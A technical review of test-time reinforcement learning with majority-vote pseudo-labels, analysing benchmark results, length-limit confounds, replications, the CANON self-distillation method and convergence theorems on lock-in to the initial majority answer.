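The name refers to training on test questions. Zuo and colleagues trained on a benchmark's own questions, without the answers, and then measured accuracy on the same questions. They did this separately for AIME 2024, the AMC competition set, MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH), and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). The table gives pass@1 before and after training, estimated from 16 samples per question.

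| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8% | 28.6 → 48.9% | 32.7 → 73.0% | 24.9 → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2% | 35.6 → 68.1% | 46.7 → 83.4% | 29.1 → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0% | 32.6 → 59.3% | 55.8 → 83.2% | 33.2 → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0% | 23.3 → 32.3% | 48.6 → 63.7% | 30.8 → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7% | 57.8 → 69.1% | 82.3 → 89.3% | 48.1 → 53.0% |

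A few cases didn't improve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points on GPQA-Diamond, and Mistral-Nemo, another open model, fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.0% on AIME both before and after training, although its average score over sampled answers had doubled. Some runs failed outright when the sampling temperature or batch size was poorly chosen.

Zuo and colleagues report that after training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy over 64 samples was considerably higher than the untrained model's majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples (maj@64) on every benchmark. On AMC, they report that the 1.5B model's final average accuracy was more than 20 points above that of its initial majority vote over 16 samples. They describe the initial vote as the upper limit of older self-training methods, though the 2022 method had already passed this limit on three of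 six benchmarks.

Their other figures make the claim look less dramatic. On AIME, the initial vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 37% of the questions, and the trained model's pass@1 was 40.2%. That is a lead of about one question out of 30, and the two figures come from different sampling temperatures. The lead on AMC is larger because the starting vote was so poor. If the final average in that run was near the 48.9% in the table, the initial vote was below 29%, hardly better than a single try. Voting helped much more than that in most of the experiments described so far, so something other than hard mathematics may have been holding the untrained model back.

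### Label accuracy and reward accuracy

Zuo and colleagues give two main reasons why a model could become more accurate than its initial majority vote. One is that the labels change during training. Training on some questions can improve the policy on others, so later votes on those questions are more often right and provide better labels. In their AMC run, pass@1 and vote accuracy rose together. This mechanism depends on transfer between questions, since a lookup table would normally just converge on the answers that were already most likely.

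The other reason is that a wrong label can still produce correct rewards. At the start of the AIME run, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were the same as the true answers would have given. The untrained model's wrong answers varied widely, and on average the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the samples. When a label is wrong, a sample with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0. The reward is wrong only for samples that match the wrong label and for samples with the correct answer.

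The 92% is less reassuring given that the model was right only 12.9% of the time. Giving every answer a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time, and GRPO would have learned nothing from those rewards.

The errors also fall on the samples that matter most. Suppose 5 of 32 answers agree on a wrong label, 2 are correct, and the other 25 are different wrong answers. The reward is right for those 25, or 78% of the group. But GRPO gives the 5 answers that match the label an advantage of +2.32 and all the others −0.43, including the 2 correct ones. The update therefore makes one wrong answer more likely and everything else less likely. High reward accuracy on mislabelled questions therefore can't explain much of the gain by itself. The useful signal more likely comes from the 37% of questions with correct labels, where every reward is right, and from what the model learns there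 that carries over to the rest.

Reward accuracy also depends on the scatter of the model's answers, which training removes. During the AIME run, reward accuracy fell from 92% but stayed above 75%, while label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%.

### Length limits and answer format

In the main experiments, Zuo and colleagues cut off every answer at 3,072 tokens. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500 and reported the average length of its answers:

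| Difficulty level | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 → 71.2% | 2,339 → 624 |
| 2 | 33.0 → 76.2% | 2,125 → 614 |
| 3 | 36.3 → 76.3% | 2,121 → 672 |
| 4 | 32.5 → 58.7% | 1,775 → 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 → 39.2% | 1,751 → 985 |

Before training, the model did worse on the easiest problems (level 1) than on level 4, and it gave its longest answers to level 1 problems. Neither result makes sense if mathematical difficulty was the main obstacle. If each level 1 answer either finished in about 624 tokens, as after training, or ran until the limit, an average of 2,339 tokens means that about 70% of the answers hit the limit. The real lengths surely varied more, but the untrained model probably failed many problems because it didn't stop and state an answer.

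Voting rewards would quickly fix the problem of responses that never reach a final answer, because those responses can't agree with the majority. Rewarding any clearly stated answer had already helped a lot in Chaudhry's control run. Zuo and colleagues take the smaller gains at the harder levels as a sign that the model lacked the knowledge to learn more. That seems right, but it doesn't explain the low starting scores at the easy levels.

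Truncating the baseline's responses lowers its initial majority-vote accuracy as well as its initial pass@1. If some of the 64 samples for a question finish, the vote can still find the right answer among them. But if nearly all of them are cut off, few answers are left to count, and a trained model can beat the initial vote merely by learning to write shorter responses.

Qwen's instruction-tuned versions of these models give a rough idea of how much of the gain ordinary post-training could produce. With greedy decoding, TTRL took Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 50.6% to 84.2% on MATH-500, and the instruction-tuned version scores 83.6%. On AIME, however, the TTRL model scored 43.3% and the instruction-tuned one 16.7%, a difference of eight questions on a set that the TTRL model had trained on.

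The length limit can't explain all of the gains. Zuo and colleagues set the limit at 32,768 tokens for reasoning models, which write much longer answers. One of these, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, still improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME, though only from 89.6% to 90.9% on MATH-500.

Another worry is that the results may be specific to Qwen models. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) cites experiments in which reinforcement learning with random or deliberately wrong rewards greatly improved the mathematics scores of Qwen models but mostly failed on other families. Under TTRL, however, the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models that answered within 3,072 tokens all improved on MATH-500, by 5 to 18 points. The Qwen2.5 models improved by 20 to 40 points, but they were base models,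 while almost all the others had been instruction-tuned. Qwen3-8B, which had extensive post-training, gained only 7 points. The very large gains may therefore come more from starting with a base model than from using Qwen.

### Replications with instruction-tuned models

Starting from a model that already finishes its answers removes much of the format problem. For this reason, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, chose five instruction-tuned models, four from Qwen and one from Llama. They ran TTRL on six benchmarks and scored the last checkpoint of each run, because without labels no one could tell whether an earlier checkpoint was better.

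Of the 30 runs, 23 improved on the starting model, 4 ended below it, and 3 collapsed. The gains were 7 to 12 points on AMC and 5 to 17 points on MATH-500, where the Llama model gained the most. So the method works on models that can already answer questions, and on models outside the Qwen family, but these runs did not repeat the earlier 40-point gains. In the worst run that finished, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

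Wang, Wang and colleagues also tracked which AMC problems Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct solved during training. The model gradually came to solve most of the problems that its initial majority vote had solved, and occasionally solved one outside that set. This result is close to what the majority-vote ceiling predicts and far from a lead of 20 points.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, got almost the same result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AMC, where accuracy rose from 43.6% to 52.4%. Their Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 8 points on MATH-500, compared with 17 or 18 in the other two studies. For Qwen3-4B, they report a rise from 52.9% to 89.1% on MATH-500. But they also count 74.4% of problems as ones this model solved reliably from the start, so the 52.9% may again partly reflect the length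 limit or answer format. On average across their models and the two benchmarks they tracked, only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, and the models got worse on many more.

Gkountouras and colleagues tested the ceiling most directly by rerunning TTRL from its released code on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a newer instruction-tuned model. On AMC, the model's pass@1 rose from 66.0% to 70.3%, while the untrained model's majority vote over 32 samples was right on 83.1% of questions. On AIME 2024, the best checkpoint reached 39.3%, compared with 56.7% for the initial vote. Three later variants of label-free reinforcement learning finished between 69.6% and 71.0% on AMC, also well below the vote. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, but GRPO trained on the true answers for three times as many steps reached only 79.6%.

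These tests used a limit of 4,608 tokens. Repeating the AMC evaluation with a limit of 3,072 lowered the untrained model's score from 66.0% to 57.3%. That drop is twice the gain from TTRL, so these comparisons are very sensitive to the token limit.

Together, the replications make it doubtful that TTRL normally raises a model's accuracy above that of its initial majority vote. The original claim may well be correct for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as tested, but that initial vote came from a raw base model with a tight length limit. With a better baseline, TTRL appears to amortize the vote only partially.

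### CANON

A reward tells the policy only whether a whole answer agreed with the vote. Gkountouras and colleagues propose a method called CANON that uses the text of a winning solution as well:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a question. Among those with the most common answer, a script picks the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
2. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives the question together with this solution, which the prompt describes as correct. The teacher doesn't write anything. It goes through each of the 32 solutions and predicts the next token at every position.
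3. The model sees only the question and trains to match the teacher's predictions on all 32 solutions, including the ones that disagree with the vote.

The loss at each token is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distribution p and the teacher's distribution q,

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q),$$

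which, unlike the KL divergence, can never exceed log 2, however much the two disagree. The teacher setup is similar to the one Molfetta and colleagues used with search records from board games, except that here the model produces the extra information itself. Training makes a single pass over the samples. On the 83 AMC questions, that is about 13 updates and 1.2 GPU-hours, compared with 8.1 for TTRL.

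The table shows Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 before and after training on each benchmark's own questions:

| Benchmark | pass@1 | maj@32 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 66.0 → 76.5% | 83.1 → 85.5% | 85.5 → 90.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 → 44.6% | 56.7 → 60.0% | 56.7 → 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30.1 → 35.8% | 43.3 → 46.7% | 46.7 → 63.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.9 → 54.6% | 62.1 → 64.7% | 74.2 → 73.7% |
| MATH-500 | 89.3 → 91.2% | 95.4 → 95.2% | 97.2 → 96.8% |

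After training, one-try accuracy is still below the untrained model's majority-vote accuracy on all five benchmarks. On the four harder ones, CANON closed 43% to 61% of the original gap. Majority-vote accuracy and pass@32 also changed, which concentrating probability on each question's most common answer would not explain by itself.

The evidence that training improves the majority vote is weak. Across AMC, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, the majority answer changed from wrong to right on 19 questions and from right to wrong on 11. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. For other models, such as Qwen3.5-9B, the majority vote on AMC didn't change.

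The increase in pass@32 on the competition sets is harder to dismiss. In a fresh draw of 64 samples per AMC question, CANON solved 94.0% of the questions at least once, compared with 86.7% for the untrained model. With up to 512 samples per question, the untrained model solved 75 of the 83 questions, as many as the trained model solved in 32 tries. The untrained model could therefore probably solve most of the newly solved questions, but only with far more samples.

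Response length may also matter here. On AIME 2024, the untrained model's majority vote was right on every question that any of its 32 samples solved, and none of its samples solved the other 13. Such a clean split is unusual for hard problems. One possible reason is that the model rarely finished its answers to those 13 questions within 4,608 tokens. If so, some of the new solutions may come from shorter answers rather than better mathematics.

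CANON's controls for format are better than TTRL's. Gkountouras and colleagues kept the training procedure the same and changed only what the teacher saw:

| What the teacher sees | AMC, pass@1 | GPQA-Diamond, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| A placeholder without content | 66.6% | 44.8% |
| The winning answer without its reasoning | 69.5% | 47.2% |
| The winning solution to a different question | 69.9% | 47.7% |
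| The winning solution (CANON) | 76.5% | 54.6% |
| A solution checked against the true answer | 76.9% | 62.5% |

A solution to the wrong question produced more than a third of the gain, presumably by showing the model what a complete solution looks like. The rest required reasoning about the question itself. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same winning solution reached only 67.4%, so most of the benefit came from the token-by-token predictions. The 2022 recipe, fine-tuning on all the agreeing chains, reached 66.5% here, with far fewer questions than in the original experiments and a model that could already lay out its answers.

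Across seven models from four families, CANON improved pass@1 in 34 of 35 combinations of model and benchmark. Transfer to new problems was weaker. After training on AMC, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 gained 7.0 points on AIME 2024. But on 29 problems from AIME 2026, which are too recent to be in its training data, pass@1 rose only from 36.1% to 37.1%, well within the noise. Repeating the procedure didn't help much. On AMC, a second round added 0.9 points and a third round erased that gain.

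The gains also depended on whether the most common answer in the original vote was correct and on its share of the votes. Gkountouras and colleagues pooled 1,493 questions from three models. Where the most common answer was correct, the gain was 21.5 points if it had less than half the votes and 4.3 points if it had at least half. Where it was wrong, the gain was 2.6 points if it had less than half the votes, but performance fell by 3.0 points on the 41 questions where it had at least half.

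## Why majority-vote training settles on one answer, right or wrong

Most replications of TTRL ended near or below the starting model's majority-vote accuracy. A short calculation shows why this would happen if the questions were independent of each other. Real training differs from the calculation in a few ways, which help explain the exceptions.

### The calculation for a single question

Take one question and let w(y) be the chance that answer y wins a vote among N samples from the current policy. Use this chance as the answer's reward, and penalise the KL divergence from the current policy with weight β. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty then gives the next policy:

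$$\pi_{k+1}(y)=\frac{\pi_k(y)\,e^{w_k(y)/\beta}}{\sum_z \pi_k(z)\,e^{w_k(z)/\beta}} .$$

All solutions with the same final answer are multiplied by the same factor, so it is enough to follow the answers.

Question B from the first section had a wrong answer with probability 0.50, the correct answer with 0.30 and another wrong answer with 0.20. With three votes and ties broken at random, their chances of winning are 0.560, 0.276 and 0.164. If β = 1, their probabilities are multiplied by 1.75, 1.32 and 1.18. After rescaling so that they sum to one, they are about 0.58, 0.26 and 0.16. Repeating this gives:

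| Round | Leading wrong answer | Correct answer | Other wrong answer | Chance that the correct answer wins the next vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% | 27.6% |
| 1 | 58% | 26% | 16% | 21.8% |
| 2 | 69% | 20% | 11% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 82% | 12% | 6% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 92% | 6% | 3% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *PowerFlow* that this process ends with all the probability on the answer that was most probable at the start. They assume that there are finitely many possible answers, that each has some probability at the start, and that one is strictly more probable than the rest. They also assume that each vote has at least two samples, that the KL penalty refers to the previous round's policy, and that the reward is an answer's exact chance of winning rather than the outcome of a particular vote.

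The main step of the proof is to swap the vote counts of the leading answer and a rival. On question B, the chance of two votes for the correct answer and one for the leading wrong answer is 13.5%. The chance of the swapped result, with two votes for the leading wrong answer and one for the correct answer, is 22.5%. Whenever a rival gets more votes than the leading answer, the swapped result is more likely, so the leading answer has the better chance of winning and its lead grows in each round. Chen and colleagues then show that these gains stay large enough for the leading answer's probability to approach 100%.

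Training converges even when the vote doesn't increase the most probable answer's advantage. With two samples, each answer's chance of winning the vote equals its probability, but training still converges because it multiplies the probabilities of more likely answers by larger factors. β changes only the speed.

For a set of independent questions, one-try accuracy therefore ends exactly at the majority-vote ceiling, measured with an unlimited number of votes. This result depends on the assumption about the KL penalty. If the penalty were always measured against the starting model, with β = 1, the leading answer to question B could never rise above 73%, because its probability relative to the others could grow by at most a factor of e. Training would then stop short of the ceiling. Lin and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in their TTRL runs, so this limit did not apply.

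Larger votes don't raise the ceiling. In their study of vote reliability, Wang and colleagues separate two sources of error, using the simple case of two possible answers. The policy's most probable answer may be wrong, or a sample of m votes may fail to find the most probable answer. If the correct answer has probability ρ, the chance of the second error is at most

$$e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}.$$

With 64 votes, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time when ρ = 0.7 and more than 99% of the time when ρ = 0.3. When Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 samples on AMC, more samples made the labels and the test accuracy steadier. But without outside information, it is impossible to tell whether a decisive majority is right.

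### When the runner-up wins

The theorem uses exact chances of winning, but real training uses the result of one vote at a time. On question B, the correct answer wins the first vote of three 27.6% of the time, and when it does, the update favours it. A few lucky early votes could put it in the lead, and later votes would then tend to keep it there.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how likely this is. They first give each answer its own adjustable score, or logit, so that the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Training then uses the same majority-vote reward as TTRL. For small steps and two close leaders,

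$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx\Phi^{c}\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

Here ζ₀ is the leader's initial advantage in score and η is the effective step size. The constant σ̄ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. Early votes count more toward it because later training amplifies their effects. Φᶜ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. If the two answers start with equal scores, each wins half the time. Answers that start well behind the two leaders almost never win.

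In one example, with ten options, groups of eight samples and a step size of 0.02, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. Under the formula, a step size a quarter as large would reduce this to about 15%. The runner-up's chance approaches zero as the step size does, consistent with the theorem.

Noise can therefore take the model past the ceiling, but only on questions where the runner-up answer is correct. Nothing in the vote makes the majority more likely to change on those questions, so noise can also make the model lose a question that the vote had right.

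### Answers that share weights

A network computes the scores of all answers from the same weights, so an update that lowers one answer's score also changes the others. Hwang and colleagues call this spillover. Suppose B and D are the two leading options on a multiple-choice question, and B's score tends to move with the scores of the weaker options. When training lowers the weaker options' scores, it also lowers B's, so D may win even if B started ahead.

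Hwang and colleagues account for this by adding a shift to the leader's initial advantage in the formula. They can calculate the shift from the network's gradients before training. Unlike the effect of noise, it doesn't disappear when the steps are small. The majority-vote ceiling can therefore fail for a network even when it trains on a single question and chance doesn't affect the votes.

They tested the predictions on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, with 500 questions for each of three instruction-tuned models. Each question had ten options, and the model answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. In most runs, they trained a small set of added weights on one question until one letter reached 95%, which they count as lock-in. Before the tests, they had settled the predictions of a simulation that assumes the effect of one score on another stays constant during training.

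The table gives the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities that the initial leader would win. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25. The table covers runs whose outcome was in doubt and in which a check before training had found that the two leading letters would stay ahead of the rest.

| Model | Simulation | Formula with spillover | Formula without spillover |
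|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.172 |

Without spillover, the formula performed at about chance level for the two smaller models. The simulation also beat a statistical model that Hwang and colleagues fitted to the outcomes. The simulation's probabilities were somewhat too extreme for the smaller models and not extreme enough for the 7B model.

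Hwang and colleagues also trained on sets of up to 64 questions at once. In the sets of 64, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of the questions, compared with 83% when they trained on the same questions separately. Training on other questions changes many outcomes, though not necessarily for the better. Questions that settle early on one answer keep pushing the others towards whichever answers won. When the answers are single letters, some of what spreads between questions may be a preference for a particular letter rather than knowledge about the subject.

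Hwang and colleagues kept training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and the winning answer stayed ahead on all 1,792 questions that locked in. This is strong evidence for lock-in under these conditions, but they did not test long written solutions or GRPO's usual clipping.

### How training can pass the starting vote

The theorem and the original TTRL result can both be right, because the theorem covers one question in isolation, while TTRL trains on a whole benchmark, where progress on one question can carry over to others.

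Suppose that, for question B, progress on other questions multiplies the weight of the correct answer by a further factor of 1.8 in every round. After one round, the leading wrong answer has 48% and the correct answer 39%. After two, they have 41% and 52%. From then on, the vote favours the correct answer, and by the theorem it would win even without this extra factor.

Weaker or later help would not be enough. In the first round, the vote alone multiplies the wrong answer's lead over the correct one by 1.33, so with help of only 1.2 per round, the correct answer would never catch up. If help of 1.8 began only after two rounds, the vote would already be multiplying the lead by 1.96 per round, and the correct answer would lose even though it still had 20% at that point.

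Training on some questions can help with others in a basic way, such as by teaching the model to finish within the token limit, which could change many votes at once. Better mathematical reasoning could spread in the same way. The theorem doesn't distinguish between the two, so scoring above the starting majority vote is not by itself evidence of better reasoning. If a bad habit spreads between questions, the model can lose correct majorities.

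Wang and colleagues found that models both gained and lost solved questions on MATH-500, as they had on AMC. After training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved about 90% of the questions that its initial majority vote had solved, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct solved nearly all of them. Both models also solved some questions that the initial vote had got wrong. The initial vote is thus a good but imperfect guide to which questions a model will solve after this training.

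### Correct answers that disappear

To examine the losses more closely, Lin and colleagues measure the flip rate, the share of questions whose majority answer has changed since the previous training step. Early in training, this rate is high and correct answers still win some of the votes. Later it falls, as each question's majority answer stops changing. They call the early period the "correct-answer extinction window" because a correct answer that hasn't taken the lead by the end of it rarely recovers.

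For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer reportedly made up 41.1% of samples while flip rates were high and 3.3% once the flips had stopped. On questions where the model ended up worse or had been wrong throughout, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none in the final third.

Some of this decline comes from the selection, since questions chosen for ending badly must have few correct votes at the end. The starting figure is more informative because it shows that many of these questions had a correct majority at first. According to the theorem, training should have settled on the correct answer for those questions. That it didn't suggests that sampling noise or training on other questions was moving votes toward wrong answers.

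How common such losses are is much less clear. Lin and colleagues classify 53.8% of Llama's MATH-500 questions as "degraded" and 0.2% as "learned". Across three models and two benchmarks, the averages are 21.6% and 0.7%, which they describe as a 31-fold difference. But the two categories have very different thresholds:

- A degraded question starts with an accuracy of at least 50% and loses more than 20 points.
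- A learned question starts below 15% and ends at 50% or more.

A question that improves from 30% to 90% counts as "marginal stable", a category described as showing no significant change, rather than a gain. We would expect training on a majority vote to produce this kind of improvement, so the 31-fold difference doesn't compare all the losses with all the gains.

The Llama figures are also hard to reconcile with the model's overall accuracy. Even if every group of questions had started as high as its definition allows, the reported changes would leave Llama at about 31% on MATH-500. Yet Lin and colleagues report that its pass@1 rose from 43.9% to 52.1% after TTRL. Wang and colleagues, who may have trained the same model with a different method, found that it still solved about 90% of the questions its initial vote had solved, so such widespread damage would be surprising. I would treat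 the 53.8% as unreliable.

The effect was smaller for the other models. On MATH-500, 13.8% of questions degraded for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. For Qwen3-4B, the right answer already had a firm lead on most questions, so fewer were at risk of degrading.

Lin and colleagues then tried to protect correct minority answers with a method called TTRL-Guard. It reduces rewards on questions whose majority keeps changing. It also gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skips updates on questions that were once contested but now have a strong majority. None of these steps uses information about which minority answers are correct.

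Average accuracy over four benchmarks was higher than with TTRL for all three models, at 29.2% against 24.1% for Llama, 45.5% against 42.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 59.7% against 57.6% for Qwen3-4B. About two thirds of the Qwen2.5-7B gain came from AIME 2025, from a difference of two to three questions out of 30. These results are some evidence that slowing the process down helps, possibly because it leaves more time for improvements on other questions before the vote settles.

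Lock-in may also not always be permanent. Wang and colleagues store a question's solutions when all 32 samples first agree on the answer. If a later vote on that question picks a different answer, their method trains on the stored solutions instead. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the method did this repeatedly during training, so some questions with a unanimous vote must later have changed their majority answer. Removing this rule lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 56.3%, which suggests that more of these changes were harmful than helpful. Unanimity among 32 samples differs slightly from the 95% threshold that Hwang and colleagues used, but long written solutions with shared weights seem to allow reversals that Hwang and colleagues' experiments never showed.

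### Collapse in long runs

A reward for agreement keeps training a model even when the agreed answers are wrong, so the model can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with this kind of reward on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 for 240 passes. Almost none of the majority answers were right at any stage, yet the share of samples that agreed with the majority rose towards 100% while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero.

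Training can collapse even when the model already answers many of the questions correctly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 43.5% of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro correctly before training, and its TTRL run on them also collapsed.

Other self-generated rewards can be worse. Wang and colleagues ran four methods on the same 30 combinations of model and benchmark. RENT, which rewards the model for being certain, collapsed in 11 of them. TTRL and Co-Reward, which rewards agreement between answers to different versions of a question, each collapsed in 3. Wang and colleagues' own method, which updates more cautiously when the vote is close and includes the stored solutions, collapsed in 2. Rewarding a solution's likelihood can cause other failures, such as very short or repetitive answers.

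A model could also earn the full reward on every question without solving any of them. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. Every vote would be unanimous, so all the answers would receive the same full reward and GRPO would leave the policy unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this by also using the reasoning that leads to an answer. After each step of a solution, they measure the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer. They reward a solution more when its steps favor its own final answer early and consistently, which correct solutions tend to do more than incorrect ones. They average this reward over all solutions with the same answer, so a minority answer with more consistent reasoning can earn a higher reward than the majority answer, and the convergence theorem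 no longer applies. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2% with this method, compared with 51.8% for GRPO trained on the true answers.

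## Verifier-trained models compared with the base model's majority vote

The majority-vote ceiling isn't a strict limit for models trained with an answer key, but their accuracy might still usually end up near it. Checking this requires the starting model's maj@k and the trained model's pass@1 on the same questions, and many papers report only one of them.

### DeepSeekMath's curves

In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek used GRPO to train its instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH. Single-answer accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark outside the reinforcement learning data, so the gain extended beyond familiar questions.

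The maj@K and pass@K curves described earlier, of which only the maj@K curves rose with training, come from repeated sampling at temperature 0.7. *DeepSeekMath* presents the curves as a graph, but gives a number for the trained model's majority vote over 64 samples on MATH. The vote scores 60.9%, which is 9.2 points above the model's 51.7% for a single answer. Since training raised maj@K, the starting model's vote must have scored below 60.9%, but it could have been above or below 51.7%. The paper therefore doesn't show whether a single answer from the trained model is as accurate as the starting model's vote.

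Later evidence on pass@k is mixed. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares six pairs of models, and in each pair, questions that only the trained model solved made up at most 2% of its successes. But in *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a 7B model's pass@k on a set of programming problems was about 10 points higher after training, for every k up to 1,024.

### Pairs of figures

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, sampled 256 answers per question from two Qwen models before and after the models were trained with an answer key on the 7,500 training questions of MATH. They did this on both the training questions and MATH-500, which gives all the data needed to compare the trained models with the base models' majority vote.

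In *Adapter Thickets*, Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models with GRPO on 2,000 MATH problems. They drew 160 answers per question at temperature 1.0, with at most 2,048 tokens each. Their scores are averages over MATH-500, GSM8K, a set of olympiad problems, Countdown, and the logic puzzle Knights and Knaves. The first four rows of the table are from Kim and colleagues, and the last two are from Williams and colleagues.

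| Starting model and questions | One try, before | Vote, before | One try, after | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 60.6% | 72.0% | 74.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training questions | 64.0% | 76.8% | 80.9% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 54.9% | 76.5% | 63.6% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, training questions | 59.3% | 80.9% | 67.9% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, five benchmarks | 28.9% | 51.3% | 36.2% | 51.6% |
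| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, five benchmarks | 29.2% | 55.6% | 38.9% | 51.5% |

One model beat the majority vote it had before training, and the other three fell 13 to 17 points short of theirs. The first model's lead of 2.2 points on MATH-500 is only 11 questions, but its lead of 4.1 points on 7,500 training questions is too large to be sampling noise. The other two models that Williams and colleagues trained, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gained a point or less in one-try accuracy.

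Gkountouras and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with GRPO on AMC questions, using the true answers. The trained model answered 79.6% of the same questions correctly in one try, compared with 83.1% for its majority vote over 32 samples before training. Results from expert iteration varied more widely, from 38 points above the majority vote before training to 13 below, though those models answered greedily instead of sampling.

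The final scores don't cluster around the starting majority vote, as they should if training naturally stopped there. Across the four models in the table and the AMC run, single-try accuracy rose by 7 to 17 points, while the starting vote was 11 to 26 points above single-try accuracy before training. The model that passed its starting vote was the one with the smallest gap. Five runs are too few to establish a rule, but they look more like training that gains a limited amount and then stops than training that approaches a ceiling.

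Results on the training questions support this reading. Qwen2.5-3B was trained with the answer key to these questions and still got only 67.9% of them right in one try, 13 points below the base model's majority vote. Poor generalisation can't explain the gap, because the model was trained on these same questions. For 92.7% of them, at least one of 256 samples from the base model was correct, so the policy had not learned most of what the verifier could teach it.

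The starting model's samples don't determine how well the trained model will perform, either. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prepared Qwen3-8B for reinforcement learning by training it to match a stronger model's predictions at every token of its own answers. On 1,024 questions, the original and the prepared model had almost the same pass@1 (18.4% and 19.3%) and pass@64 (80.4% and 80.0%). After the same reinforcement learning, the original averaged 51.9% over eight benchmarks and the prepared model averaged 59.2%. A third version, fine-tuned on the stronger model's written solutions, had the highest average before reinforcement learning and the lowest afterwards, at 47.5%. Models with similar pass@k curves can still have different majority votes, because pass@k ignores how the wrong answers are distributed. But pass@k evidently misses something that matters for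 training.

### Length limits and prompts

The first row of the table is less reliable than it looks because the starting model's score depends heavily on the testing conditions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 60.6% on MATH-500 in that row, but only 32.7% in the TTRL experiments. TTRL then raised its score to 73.0% on the same 500 questions, a gain of 40.3 points, but that is only one point above the 72.0% that Kim and colleagues measured for the untrained model's majority vote.

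Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, studied the effect of length limits by comparing 20 released models with the models they had started from. All the starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, so one can split one-try accuracy into two factors:

$$\text{pass@1}=P(\text{finished})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{finished}).$$

At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the first factor accounted for 82% of the total change. Yang also selected problems on which the trained model finished more often and scored higher at the 4,000-token limit. On these problems, the trained model scored 68% at that limit and its starting model scored 44%, but the starting model scored 80% with 64,000 tokens. Yang selected the problems using half of the samples and calculated the scores from the other half, so the selection doesn't explain the result. Yang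 recommends comparing a model with its starting point only at or above the length limit used in training.

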